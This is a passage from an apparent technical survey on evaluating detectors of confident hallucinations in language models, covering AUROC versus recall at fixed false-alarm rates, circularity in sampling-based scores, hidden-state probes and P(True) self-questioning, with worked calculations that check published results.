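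Detectors that count agreement among a few samples produce only a few distinct scores, so they also need a rule for scores equal to the threshold. If most confident answers have an entropy of exactly zero, a threshold of zero flags every answer if ties are flagged and almost none if they aren't. Gao flags only scores strictly above the threshold, which keeps the guarantee valid.

The guarantee assumes that the test answers resemble those used to set the threshold. Gao tested the guarantee on software agents under attack from instructions hidden in the data they read. Thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 19% to 20% on the test cases. The procedure therefore includes the false-alarm rate measured on the test questions as well as the intended rate.

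The false-alarm rate also has to refer to the unit a reviewer sees, whether that is a single claim or a whole answer. A detector that checks each claim in a long answer might raise a false alarm on 5% of correct claims. By Gao's calculation for repeated checks, an answer with ten correct claims would then have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm, if the checks are independent.

### Why AUROC cannot stand in for recall

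*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, uses AUROC as its primary metric, and Tan and colleagues report nothing else for confident errors.

AUROC averages recall over every possible false-alarm rate. Rates below 10% make up a tenth of that range, so a detector could catch no errors at those rates and still reach an AUROC of 0.90. That detector would be useless to an operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms.

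A detector with the lower AUROC can also be the better choice. For example, a detector that recognizes half of the confident errors perfectly but can't tell the other half from right answers has an AUROC of 0.75 (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5). At a 3% false-alarm rate, it catches about 52% of the errors. A detector whose scores for right and wrong answers follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.85, catches only about 34% at the same false-alarm rate.

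Measurements show similar gaps between AUROC and recall. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes that mark invented names and other entities in long answers. The stronger probes had AUROCs of about 0.9 but recall of only about 0.7 at a 10% false-alarm rate. Gao's best monitor for high-stakes inputs had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of those inputs at a threshold guaranteed to keep false alarms to 5%. The guarantee accounts for some of the missed inputs, because only 69 examples were available to set the threshold. The resulting threshold was strict and produced false alarms on just 0.7% of the test inputs.

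Gao also found a case where AUROC fell while recall rose. Training a refusal monitor to do well at false-alarm rates below 10%, instead of across the whole range, lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. Its recall at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%, and its false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing the detector with the highest AUROC can therefore mean choosing one with lower recall. The result doesn't establish this training as a reliable way to improve monitors, because Gao had already seen the test results when trying it, and a version aimed at 5% made recall much worse.

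A high AUROC also needs checking, and *PARALLAX* (2026) applies three checks to every AUROC above 0.85. One resamples the test set to compute an interval. Another compares the detector with a baseline that uses only the text, and treats a difference of less than 0.05 as a sign that the detector adds no information beyond the wording. This comparison matters because confident errors may cluster in certain topics, so a probe could appear to recognize mistakes when it has only learned to recognize questions about obscure footballers. The remaining check shuffles the test labels and looks for an average AUROC near 0.5. It is much weaker, because randomly shuffled labels give an average of 0.5 for any fixed set of scores, even those of a detector trained on the test answers. Shuffling the training labels and retraining the probe is more informative.

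### The 97% rule and the do-nothing control

Huang and colleagues tested ways of removing confident errors and required in advance that at least 97% of the confident right answers stay right. If a system withholds every answer its detector flags, this means a false-alarm rate of at most 3% on the confident subset. The share of confident errors removed is then the recall at that rate. In the invented set, the detector could flag at most 16 of the 560 right answers.

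Without such a condition, almost any method can look effective. Huang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer "I do not know" if it was not completely confident, which removed 74.8% of its confident errors but also 34.8% of its confident right answers.

The 97% figure is a convention that suits systems in which a flagged answer is lost. Where a flag only sends the answer to a person, a team might accept flagging 10% of right answers. Even 3% can be too many when right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones. Huang and colleagues used equal numbers of each and reported the errors removed minus the right answers spoiled. For Mistral-7B, instructing the model to admit doubt removed 47 of about 600 errors and spoiled 17 of about 600 right answers, a net gain of 30. But by their counts, the model gives at least about three confident right answers for every confident error. At three to one, the same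 rates would spoil 51 right answers for every 47 errors removed.

Some errors also disappear without any attempt to correct them. As a control, Huang and colleagues generated the answers again with ordinary greedy decoding. This removed 3.7% of the confident errors for Mistral-7B, 3.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5% for each of two other models. Greedy decoding should give the same answer each time, so the changes presumably come from small differences in prompts, length limits or grading between the two runs.

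Any method that generates a new answer gets this improvement automatically, so the evaluator has to subtract it. A decoding method that contrasts the model's late and earlier layers removed 3.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors, or 0.2 percentage points after subtracting the control. The instruction to admit doubt removed 7.8% of Mistral-7B's confident errors, or 4.1 points after subtracting the control.

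For a detector that only flags existing answers, the baseline is instead random flagging, which has a recall equal to its false-alarm rate. Huang and colleagues tuned an entropy threshold for Mistral-7B that caught 8.3% of confident errors while flagging 2.3% of right answers, so its recall was 6 percentage points better than chance. The false-alarm rate is based on 7 flags among about 300 right answers. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 5%, so the result is compatible with the 97% rule but can't establish that the detector meets it.

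### When the detector's own signal picked the errors

When an evaluator selects errors on which all samples agree and then scores the same samples with semantic entropy, every selected error gets the lowest possible score, and the detector's AUROC follows from the selection alone. If q is the share of right answers with unanimous samples, each error ties with that share and looks less suspect than the rest, which gives

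AUROC = q / 2

The AUROC is 0.40 when 80% of right answers are unanimous, regardless of the model or the questions. If the comparison includes only unanimous right answers, all the scores tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

This failure means that anyone who relies on the detector will miss these errors. But it follows from the definition, so it is not evidence that confident errors are harder to detect in general. Drawing new samples changes the result only a little when the answers are very stable. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is close to guessing or below it. Two of the eight values were above 0.5, which would be impossible if the tests had used the same samples, grouped in the same way, both to select the errors and to score them.

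Darshan and colleagues examined this circularity in the most detail. They divided errors into those that a majority of three samples repeated and those that varied. They measured how well a detector separated each group from right answers, and called the difference between the two AUROCs the gap. When the detector was simple disagreement among the samples, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated ones. The gap was between 0.35 and 0.46 in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. But the disagreement score had a correlation of −0.94 or stronger with the quantity that defined the groups, so it was nearly the inverse of the rule used to select them.

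They next kept the groups fixed and replaced the detector with two others. One measured how few words the full responses shared, and the other used a separate language model to measure how far apart their meanings were. The gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 for words and between 0.08 and 0.26 for meaning, but it remained positive in all twelve combinations, with intervals that excluded zero. Changing the detector removes only part of the circularity, because both measures still depend on how much the same three responses differ.

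For a stricter test they drew eighteen samples from LLaDA for each of 50 questions per dataset. Nine samples decided whether a question counted as an error and which group it belonged to, and the other nine supplied the detector's score. They repeated this with fifty random splits. The LLaDA results at each stage were:

| AUROC gap for LLaDA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement, same samples | 0.457 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
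| Shared words, same samples | 0.126 | 0.219 | 0.134 |
| Meaning, same samples | 0.142 | 0.172 | 0.083 |
| Shared words, separate samples | 0.306 | 0.135 | 0.065 |
| Meaning, separate samples | 0.288 | 0.078 | 0.019 |

The gap nearly disappears on PopQA, where it was positive in only 76% of the splits with the meaning-based measure. It was positive in every split on the other two datasets, but that isn't conclusive because all fifty splits reuse the same 50 questions. The TriviaQA gap is more than twice as large with separate samples as with shared ones. Separate samples remove circularity, which shouldn't increase the gap, so the difference probably comes from which 50 questions the test used and how many samples it drew. The small PopQA gap is therefore uncertain too.

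The best evidence that repeated errors are harder to detect comes from a signal that uses only one sample at a time. Darshan and colleagues trained a detector on the diffusion step at which LLaDA fixed each answer word and on its confidence at that step. The gap was 0.09 to 0.12 and statistically clear on all three datasets. For Dream, the other diffusion model, it was 0.04 to 0.16 and clear only on PopQA. So for LLaDA, about a quarter of the raw gap seems to reflect a real difference in difficulty.

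Their definition of a right answer also exaggerates the raw gap. Only questions with three wrong samples count as errors, so the "right" group includes questions that the model got right once and wrong twice. The samples for those questions disagree, which makes the "right" group look more suspect and lowers the AUROC for repeated errors. Comparing confident errors with confident right answers would avoid this.

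Circularity can also affect comparisons between detectors. Chauhan looks at where pairs of detectors disagree within the consistency and token-confidence grid. The two scores that define the grid can disagree only in the cells where one is high and the other low, so their pattern of disagreement is fixed in advance. Chauhan acknowledges this and relies mainly on judge models, whose scores are not used to define the grid. An evaluator measuring recall can likewise select errors with one kind of signal and test detectors that use another, such as a sampling detector on errors with high token probability.

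### A table that contradicts itself

A few lines of arithmetic can reveal that reported results are wrong. Huang and colleagues compared detectors on 500 confident errors and 500 confident right answers from each of two models. For self-consistency, which scores answers by agreement among ten samples, they report:

| | AUROC | Precision-recall area | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
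| Mistral-7B | 0.535 | 0.981 | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.516 | 1.000 | 0.0% |

The precision-recall area is the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. On a balanced set, it is about 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Self-consistency therefore looks close to guessing in the first column and almost perfect in the other two.

The two results cannot both be true. If the detector reaches 95% recall at a false-alarm rate of 8.2%, its recall is at least 95% at all higher false-alarm rates, which make up the remaining 91.8% of the range. The AUROC must therefore be at least 0.95 × 0.918, or 0.87. For Qwen3-8B, it must be at least 0.95.

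The two AUROC values also appear in the results of a separate experiment on sampling temperature, so the rows may combine figures from different calculations. An AUROC near 0.5 is more plausible because these models often repeat their confident errors, but both sets of numbers need to be recomputed before anyone cites them.

Tied scores can cause a milder version of this problem. If a detector gives every answer the same score, its precision-recall area on a balanced set should be 0.5. Some software instead draws a straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to 0.5 at full recall, which gives an area of 0.75. This might explain another entry for Qwen3-8B, where a detector based on a layer number has an AUROC of 0.499 and a precision-recall area of 0.781, but the effect is much too small to explain 0.981.

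Recall figures can be checked for consistency, because overall recall must equal the average of the recalls on confident and other errors, weighted by the number of errors in each group. In the TriviaQA results from Darshan and colleagues, 77.4% of the errors were repeated. Recall was 58% on those and 92% on the rest, so overall recall should be 0.774 × 58% + 0.226 × 92% = 65.7%, which rounds to the reported 66%.

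### Measuring recall without an answer key

Live questions don't come with reference answers. The confidence rule still works without them because it depends only on the model's output, and the detector still works too. But the operator doesn't know how many errors the detector missed, and can only estimate that number with an audit.

Suppose the invented test set were live traffic. The operator sees 650 confident answers, of which the detector flags 101. Reviewers check all the flags and find 45 errors. That leaves 549 unflagged answers, too many to check, so they check a random sample of 200 and find 16 wrong. The calculation is:

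- share of unflagged answers that are wrong: 16 / 200 = 8%
- errors missed: 0.08 × 549 ≈ 44
- recall: 45 / (45 + 44) ≈ 51%

The true values in the invented set are 45 missed errors and 50% recall. The audit also gives an estimated false-alarm rate of 10% (56 of about 561 right answers).

The 95% interval for the share of wrong answers is wide, about 5% to 13%, because the estimate depends on only 16 errors. That range corresponds to between 27 and 69 missed errors and a recall between 39% and 62%. The true interval is somewhat narrower, because the sample covers more than a third of the unflagged answers. Even if a sample of 200 contained no errors, the share of wrong answers could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 8 of the 549.

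The sample has to be random within the unflagged confident answers. User complaints are a poor substitute because users are unlikely to notice confident errors. As in grading, reviewers should receive flagged and unflagged answers mixed together, without being told which are which.

Reviewers' mistakes matter here, as in grading, because most of the sampled answers are right. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of the 184 right answers, they will count about 18 errors instead of 16, and the estimated recall will fall from 51% to 48%. If they accept some wrong answers that sound plausible, the estimate will be too high. A second reviewer should therefore look up every answer the first rejects and a random selection of those the first accepts.

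## Testing output signals and hidden-state probes

Token probabilities take almost no extra work to use, so any other detector has to outperform them. A probe needs labeled errors and access to the model's hidden states, so it is worth building only if it catches confident errors that the output signals miss. Those signals still carry some information about which confident answers are wrong, because answers above the confidence threshold still vary in confidence.

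### Semantic energy

Ma and colleagues tried to break the ties that semantic entropy leaves between unanimous answers. They used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The conversion, called softmax, is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Only the differences between logits affect the result. If the two candidate tokens have logits of 10 and 6, the probability of the first is 0.98, and with logits of 20 and 16 it is exactly the same. Semantic energy keeps the overall level that softmax discards. The idea comes from research on classifiers, which found that inputs resembling the training data get higher logits than unfamiliar ones.

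For a group C of samples with the same meaning, out of n samples in total, the score is

U = −(1/n) · Σ over samples i in C of [ (1/Tᵢ) · Σₜ z(xₜ) ]

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in sample i and z(xₜ) is the logit of the token the model chose at step t. If all samples agree, U is simply the average logit with its sign reversed, and a higher value marks the answer as more suspect.

On questions with unanimous samples, the results were:

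| Model and questions | Right answers | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, semantic energy | Errors caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 56% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 75% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 13% |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese SimpleQA | 77% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 12% |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 86% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 17% |

The last column is converted from the results of Ma and colleagues, who treat right answers as the positive class and report the share of wrong answers that pass when 95% of the right ones do. The remaining wrong answers are the ones a detector would catch at a 5% false-alarm rate. Guessing would catch 5% of errors, so semantic energy catches two to four times as many as chance but still misses at least four in five.

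It isn't clear that this result depends on using logits. The only baseline was semantic entropy, which cannot score above 0.50 on these questions. Sequence probability, like the logits, differs between unanimous answers, and it might have done as well. Another weakness, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge, is that the training loss depends only on probabilities and so does not fix the overall level of the logits. Logits behave like a measure of familiarity only because of side effects of how training initializes and regularizes the network, so there is no reason to expect a threshold that works for one model to work for another.

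### Entropy among near-certain answers

Huang and colleagues looked for remaining signals of error among answers with a sequence probability of at least 0.95. The best they found was final-layer entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities over its whole vocabulary. Entropy can differ even when the chosen token's probability is the same. If that token has a probability of 0.96, the entropy is 0.17 nats when one other token has the remaining 0.04, and 0.32 nats when forty other tokens have 0.001 each.

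They compared it with several other signals on 500 confident errors and 500 confident right answers from each of two instruction-tuned models:

| Signal | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Layer at which the top token settles | 0.608 | 0.499 |
| Gap between the two highest logits | 0.609 | 0.697 |
| Sequence probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
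| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Sequence probability detects errors to some extent even though it was used to select the answers, because the errors tend to lie closer to 0.95 than the right answers do. Entropy improves the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, but with 500 errors, sampling alone can move an AUROC by about 0.03 either way.

An entropy threshold low enough to catch 95% of confident errors also flagged 85% of the right answers for Mistral-7B and 76% for Qwen3-8B. An operator therefore couldn't practically use either model's entropy score to catch nearly all confident errors.

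An operator might instead withhold a fixed share of the answers. Huang and colleagues tried this on all the answers that passed the 0.95 rule (5,537 for Mistral-7B and 6,965 for Qwen3-8B). Withholding the 20% with the highest entropy raised the accuracy of the answers given from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B.

Such gains are hard to compare with other detectors until one converts them to recall. If accuracy is a before withholding and a′ afterwards, and the system still gives a share c of the answers, then

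recall = 1 − c · (1 − a′) / (1 − a)

false-alarm rate = 1 − c · a′ / a

For Mistral-7B this gives a recall of 30% at a false-alarm rate of 17%. For Qwen3-8B it gives 37% at 14%. Withholding by sequence probability produced the same accuracies to a tenth of a point, so entropy added nothing here. (The same table also has a column for the average error rate over all levels of withholding, which nobody should cite. It gives 0.508 for random withholding with Mistral-7B, but random withholding leaves the error rate where it was, at 0.254.)

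Stricter limits on false alarms reduce recall to a few percent. Across four models, an entropy rule tuned to keep at least 97% of the right answers caught between 4.8% and 8.3% of the confident errors. Looser thresholds removed 28% of the confident errors and 11.5% of the right answers for Qwen3-8B, and 65% and 46.5% for the preference-tuned Tülu 3 model.

Long answers make detection harder, because the model generates each claim from text that includes its earlier claims. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models against the web and computed semantic entropy for the unsupported ones. Average entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that began a run. The claims that followed another were also almost four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). The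 comparison includes no supported claims, so it gives neither recall nor a false-alarm rate. But a threshold chosen on the first error in a run will probably miss more of the later ones, so evaluators who test a detector on long answers should report recall separately for first and later errors.

### How to train a probe

A probe has access to more than the output distribution. At every layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B, and many different lists lead to the same next-token probabilities. Training a probe takes five steps:

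1. Collect answers from the model and label them right or wrong, with separate sets for training, validation and testing.
2. Choose a token position. The last token of the answer is a common choice, because its hidden state can reflect the whole question and answer.
3. Run each question and answer through the model and save the hidden state at that position for every layer.
4. Train one classifier per layer to predict the label.
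5. Keep the layer that does best on the validation set, and use the test set only once.

The simplest classifier is logistic regression, which gives each number in the hidden state h a weight and computes

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Tan and colleagues used a small neural network instead, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that network has about 1.1 million weights, compared with 4,097 for logistic regression. Confident errors are scarce, so a network of this size can easily memorize its training set. To limit this, they kept the version from the point in training where it did best on the validation set.

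A trained probe adds almost no computation and needs only one answer per question. But it requires access to the model's hidden states, so it can't be used on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash that are available only through an API.

### Probes on errors that every sample repeats

Probes learn from examples, so a probe might do badly on self-consistent errors only because it has seen few of them. Tan and colleagues removed this explanation by building two matched sets for each model and dataset. One contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent errors, in equal numbers, and each came with the same number of right answers. They tested four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral) on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. That makes eight tests per detector. Each cell shows the range of AUROCs with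 the mean in brackets:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 (0.46) | 0.82–0.92 (0.88) |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 (0.56) | 0.65–0.86 (0.75) |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 (0.75) | 0.86–0.92 (0.89) |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 (0.81) | 0.86–0.96 (0.91) |

On inconsistent errors, semantic entropy nearly matches the probes without any training. On self-consistent errors it is useless, while the probes' AUROC drops by about 0.1. The probes are therefore by far the best of these detectors, but still mediocre. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the probes' mean AUROC of 0.81 would correspond to a recall of about 48% at a 10% false-alarm rate. Probes trained on the other dataset, with a mean AUROC of 0.75, would catch about 37% of errors at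 that rate, and token probability would catch about 15%.

Two features of the design probably inflate the probes' results. The first is that the probes were trained on the same kind of error they had to detect. If inconsistent errors are more common, a probe trained on all of a model's errors will learn mostly from those, and the experiment doesn't show how well such a probe finds self-consistent errors.

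The other is that Tan and colleagues did not restrict the right answers to confident ones. Every error in the self-consistent set has unanimous samples, but some of the right answers presumably don't, so certainty within that set is a sign that an answer is wrong. For the Mistral model on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36, so a detector that flagged low entropy instead of high would have reached 0.64. A probe can learn this reversed pattern from the training data, but the pattern would be wrong on real traffic, where unanimous answers are more likely to be right than others. The effect is too small to explain the probe results, since reversed semantic entropy has a mean AUROC of only 0.54. But it could account for part of the probes' advantage, and comparing confident errors with confident right answers would remove it.

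### Probes on errors with high token probability

Huang and colleagues made that comparison, with 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong answers that all had a sequence probability of at least 0.95. They trained logistic regression probes at four of the 32 layers in three versions of Mistral-7B. One had ordinary preference tuning, and another had a form of it that limits how far training can push the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one. They measured AUROC by cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves in turn as the test set:

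| Version of Mistral-7B | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary preference tuning | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Limited preference tuning | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

These values are close to those Tan's group found using a different rule for confidence. They also exceed the 0.69 that final-layer entropy reached for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, although the model versions and samples differ.

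The probe results seem to conflict with the paper's claim that hidden states give no early warning of a confident error, since a probe at layer 8 already has an AUROC of about 0.74. Huang and colleagues based that claim on a different test, in which they used the model's own output step to translate each layer's hidden states into token probabilities. Right and wrong confident answers followed almost the same path. In both groups, the token the model eventually output became the most probable at about layer 27 or 28 and stayed so. Translating a hidden state into token probabilities evidently loses information that a trained classifier can use.

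The source of the 2,000 errors is unclear. In every table that counts confident errors for a base version of Mistral-7B, the total is below 200 across all 22,267 questions. The version with limited preference tuning made 1,480 at the same stage of training, so neither could have supplied 2,000 of its own. Perhaps all three versions processed one shared set of answers that came mostly from another model. If so, the results for the base version show that its hidden states help predict which questions another model gets wrong, not that they help detect its own confident errors.

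### Recall of a detector for a diffusion model

Recall isn't available for any of these probe experiments, so AUROC has to substitute for it. Darshan and colleagues did measure recall for the LLaDA detector mentioned earlier. LLaDA's ordinary confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it averaged 0.951 for right answers and 0.950 for wrong ones, and its AUROC was 0.50 on all three datasets.

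The detector is a logistic regression on 36 features: 12 measure consistency between three samples, 10 describe the question, 9 describe how the model settles on each word, and 5 describe the partial answer. It does not use the hidden states themselves. LLaDA produces an answer in 128 steps, and the detector computes a score at 31 points along the way. A right answer counts as a false alarm if the detector flags it at any of these points. The threshold limits false alarms to at most 30% of right answers.

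| Dataset | Recall on repeated errors | Recall on other errors | Median step of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58% | 92% | 28 |
| HotpotQA | 63% | 85% | 24 |
| PopQA | 84% | 94% | 8 |

Under the same bell-curve assumption, a 10% limit on false alarms would reduce recall on repeated errors to roughly 29%, 34% and 59%. The first two are lower than the 48% estimated for probes trained and tested on one dataset, though the models, questions and rule for counting an answer as confident all differ.

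With only agreement between the final answers as a feature, AUROC on all errors together was 0.61 on TriviaQA, 0.61 on HotpotQA and 0.66 on PopQA. Using the full set of consistency features raised these scores to 0.70, 0.70 and 0.81, and adding the remaining 24 features raised them to 0.73, 0.75 and 0.90. Those 24 features helped most on PopQA, where recall on repeated errors was also highest.

Darshan and colleagues trained one detector only on the timing and confidence of each answer word, without comparing samples. Its AUROC on repeated errors was 0.63 on TriviaQA, 0.60 on HotpotQA and 0.79 on PopQA. For Dream, it was between 0.60 and 0.65. How a diffusion model arrives at an answer therefore carries some information about repeated errors, but apart from the 0.79 on PopQA, this signal is about as weak as the best output signals of ordinary models.

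### What a probe may be responding to

The median detection on PopQA came at step 8 of 128, when most of the answer was probably still unsettled. A detector that succeeds this early and uses ten features describing the question may be recognizing questions that LLaDA tends to get wrong. Probes on hidden states raise the same doubt, because a probe can separate right answers from wrong ones by responding to the truth of the answer, the topic or difficulty of the question, the model's uncertainty, or the wording.

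The datasets make it easy for a probe to learn shortcuts. PopQA's questions come from fixed templates such as "What is X's occupation?". Chauhan suggests that when a model lacks information about the person, it sometimes settles on the template's most common answer, such as "politician", and repeats it confidently. A probe could learn to flag "politician" as a likely error without representing anything about the person.

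A probe can score above chance just by recognizing which dataset a question comes from. In one set of counts from Huang and colleagues, instruction-tuned Mistral-7B made 1,180 confident errors on PopQA and 450 on TriviaQA, but gave similar numbers of confident right answers, 4,520 on PopQA and 4,453 on TriviaQA. PopQA therefore supplies 72% of the confident errors but only 50% of the confident right answers. On a random sample from both datasets, a classifier that flagged all PopQA questions and no others would have an AUROC of 0.61. A probe's AUROC of 0.80 on such a mixture is therefore less impressive than it seems, because the dataset alone gives 0.61 rather than the 0.50 expected by chance.

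Several controls can separate these explanations:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Train the same probe on the last token of the question, before the answer begins | Whether the question alone is enough |
| Train a text classifier on the question and answer, without hidden states | Whether topic or wording is enough |
| Leave whole topics or question templates out of the training set | Whether the probe has learned which topics go wrong |
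| Predict errors from token probability and entropy, then add the probe's score | Whether the probe adds anything to the model's visible uncertainty |
| Compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question | Whether the probe responds to the answer when the question is constant |

The most demanding control keeps the question constant. An evaluator can give the model its own wrong answer and the reference answer to the same question, then count how often the probe rates the wrong one as more likely to be an error. Guessing would give 50%. But the model did not write the reference answer, so the probe may respond to text to which the model assigns low probability. The evaluator can avoid this problem by using questions that the model answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another, like those that Simhi and colleagues collected, because the model wrote both answers. The evaluator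 then has to pair each prompt equally often with right and wrong answers, or the probe may learn to recognize the prompt.

A probe that responds only to difficulty can still be useful, since confident answers to hard questions deserve more checking. But it will flag right answers to hard questions and miss errors, including popular misconceptions, on questions that look easy. It also can't identify which of two conflicting answers to the same question is wrong.

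Moving a probe to another dataset tests for some of these shortcuts. In the matched sets from Tan and colleagues, moving the probe between science and trivia lowered the mean AUROC by 0.06 on self-consistent errors and by 0.02 on inconsistent ones. So probes for self-consistent errors rely more on cues specific to one dataset, but most of what they learn carries over. A probe that transfers could still be detecting difficulty, because obscure subjects are hard in both datasets, or the reversed-certainty cue, because both sets were built the same way. Darshan's diffusion detector showed a similar drop, with its mean AUROC falling from 0.79 to 0.75 when it was trained on two datasets and tested on the third.

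A move to a different kind of question can do far more damage. Chauhan trained logistic regression probes on Llama 3 8B's right and wrong TriviaQA answers, then tested them on the model's answers to the 500 unanswerable questions, where only an admission of uncertainty counts as right. The probe on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA in a version of the model with compressed weights, but only 0.44 on the unanswerable questions. Without compression, the results on the unanswerable questions were:

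| Layer | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.54–0.72 |
| 16 | 0.47 | not reported |
| 24 | 0.61 | 0.51–0.71 |
| 32 (last) | 0.43 | 0.33–0.52 |

After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 is distinguishable from guessing, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73. The intervals are wide because the model expressed uncertainty in only 36 of its 500 answers. The signal appears at layer 8, vanishes at layer 16 and returns at layer 24 for no obvious reason, so chance may account for much of the pattern.

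The meaning of "right" changed between training and testing, so the low scores are weak evidence about whether the hidden states contain the relevant information. Answers to these questions are graded only by a list of phrases, so a search for those phrases would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a probe trained on trivia was not trained to detect them. A probe trained on the unanswerable questions themselves might have shown whether the information is there, but it had only 18 right answers to learn from and was also indistinguishable from guessing.

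## Testing self-questioning and relation tests

An evaluator who lacks the hidden states or labeled errors that a probe needs can still ask the model more questions. In self-questioning, the evaluator asks the model about the answer it gave. In a relation test, the evaluator asks about a changed version of the question or answer. With both methods, the second response may depend on the same mistake as the first, and the more often this happens, the fewer confident errors they can catch.

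### The probability of "True"

The usual self-questioning score, P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.7 for Sydney as the capital of Australia, the answer's error score is 0.3. This method needs one extra query and access to token probabilities, but no training or repeated sampling.

Tan and colleagues included P(True) in their matched tests of self-consistent and inconsistent errors. Its AUROCs were:

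| Model | Science, self-consistent | Science, inconsistent | Trivia, self-consistent | Trivia, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The mean for P(True) falls from 0.79 on inconsistent errors to 0.66 on self-consistent ones, a smaller drop than for token probability or semantic entropy. P(True) was also the best of the three untrained detectors on self-consistent errors in six of the eight tests. But if the scores followed bell curves of equal width, 0.66 would correspond to a recall of only about 25% at a 10% false-alarm rate, roughly half of what the probes would reach.

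P(True) may do slightly better than this on a proper confident subset. These tests did not require right answers to be self-consistent. If the model gives "True" a lower probability for right answers that varied, they are harder to distinguish from errors, which lowers the AUROC.

Figures that Chauhan published for another purpose make it possible to calculate recall for one model. Llama 3 8B answered 500 TriviaQA questions and got 205 wrong. A check for contradictions among five fresh samples flagged 142 of the errors and 58 of the right answers, which left 63 errors and 237 right answers that looked consistent. The published overlaps between the two detectors imply these results for P(True):

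| | Errors flagged by P(True) | Right answers flagged by P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that passed the agreement check | 28 of 63 (44%) | 35 of 237 (15%) |
| Answers that failed it | 119 of 142 (84%) | 29 of 58 (50%) |

The first row gives recall and the false-alarm rate on the same confident subset. P(True) caught about three times as many of these errors as random flagging would have. The 95% interval for the 44% figure is 33% to 57%, and the result is probably somewhat optimistic because Chauhan fitted both thresholds on these same answers. The agreement check was also much looser than requiring fifteen identical samples.

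The threshold for P(True) in this case was 0.996, so an answer given a 99% probability of being true would still be flagged. Flagging only answers below 0.5 would probably have missed many of the errors, which is why the threshold cannot come from the literal meaning of the probability.

It also helps to use the probability, P(True), instead of asking the model to state a rating. Chauhan had each model rate its own answers on a fixed scale, and P(True) had the higher AUROC in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, counting all errors. A rating scale has only a few values, so many answers tie.

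The two exceptions came from the 500 unanswerable questions, where P(True) can rank wrong answers above right ones. Its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.33 there, compared with 0.68 on TriviaQA. Only an admission of uncertainty counts as right on these questions, so GPT-4o gave "True" a higher probability for the fabricated answer in about two thirds of pairs of a fabricated answer and an admission. Llama 3 8B scored 0.45 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.51, both compatible with guessing.

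Chauhan attributes this result to GPT-4o's self-evaluation reflecting the same misplaced confidence as its fabricated answers. But the model may also give "True" a low probability just because "nobody knows" is an odd thing to call true or false. The AUROC covers all 500 answers, not a confident subset, and only 47 of them were admissions. An operator would usually handle admissions separately and would want to know whether fabrications score lower than confident right answers to ordinary questions, which this AUROC doesn't measure.

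### Self-review and "I do not know"

Other forms of self-questioning rely on what the model writes. Huang and colleagues tested two. In the first, the prompt tells the model to answer "I do not know" unless it is completely confident. In the second, the model answers, then receives its answer back in a second turn with a request to check it. The model should repeat the answer if it is certain, and otherwise correct it or write "I do not know".

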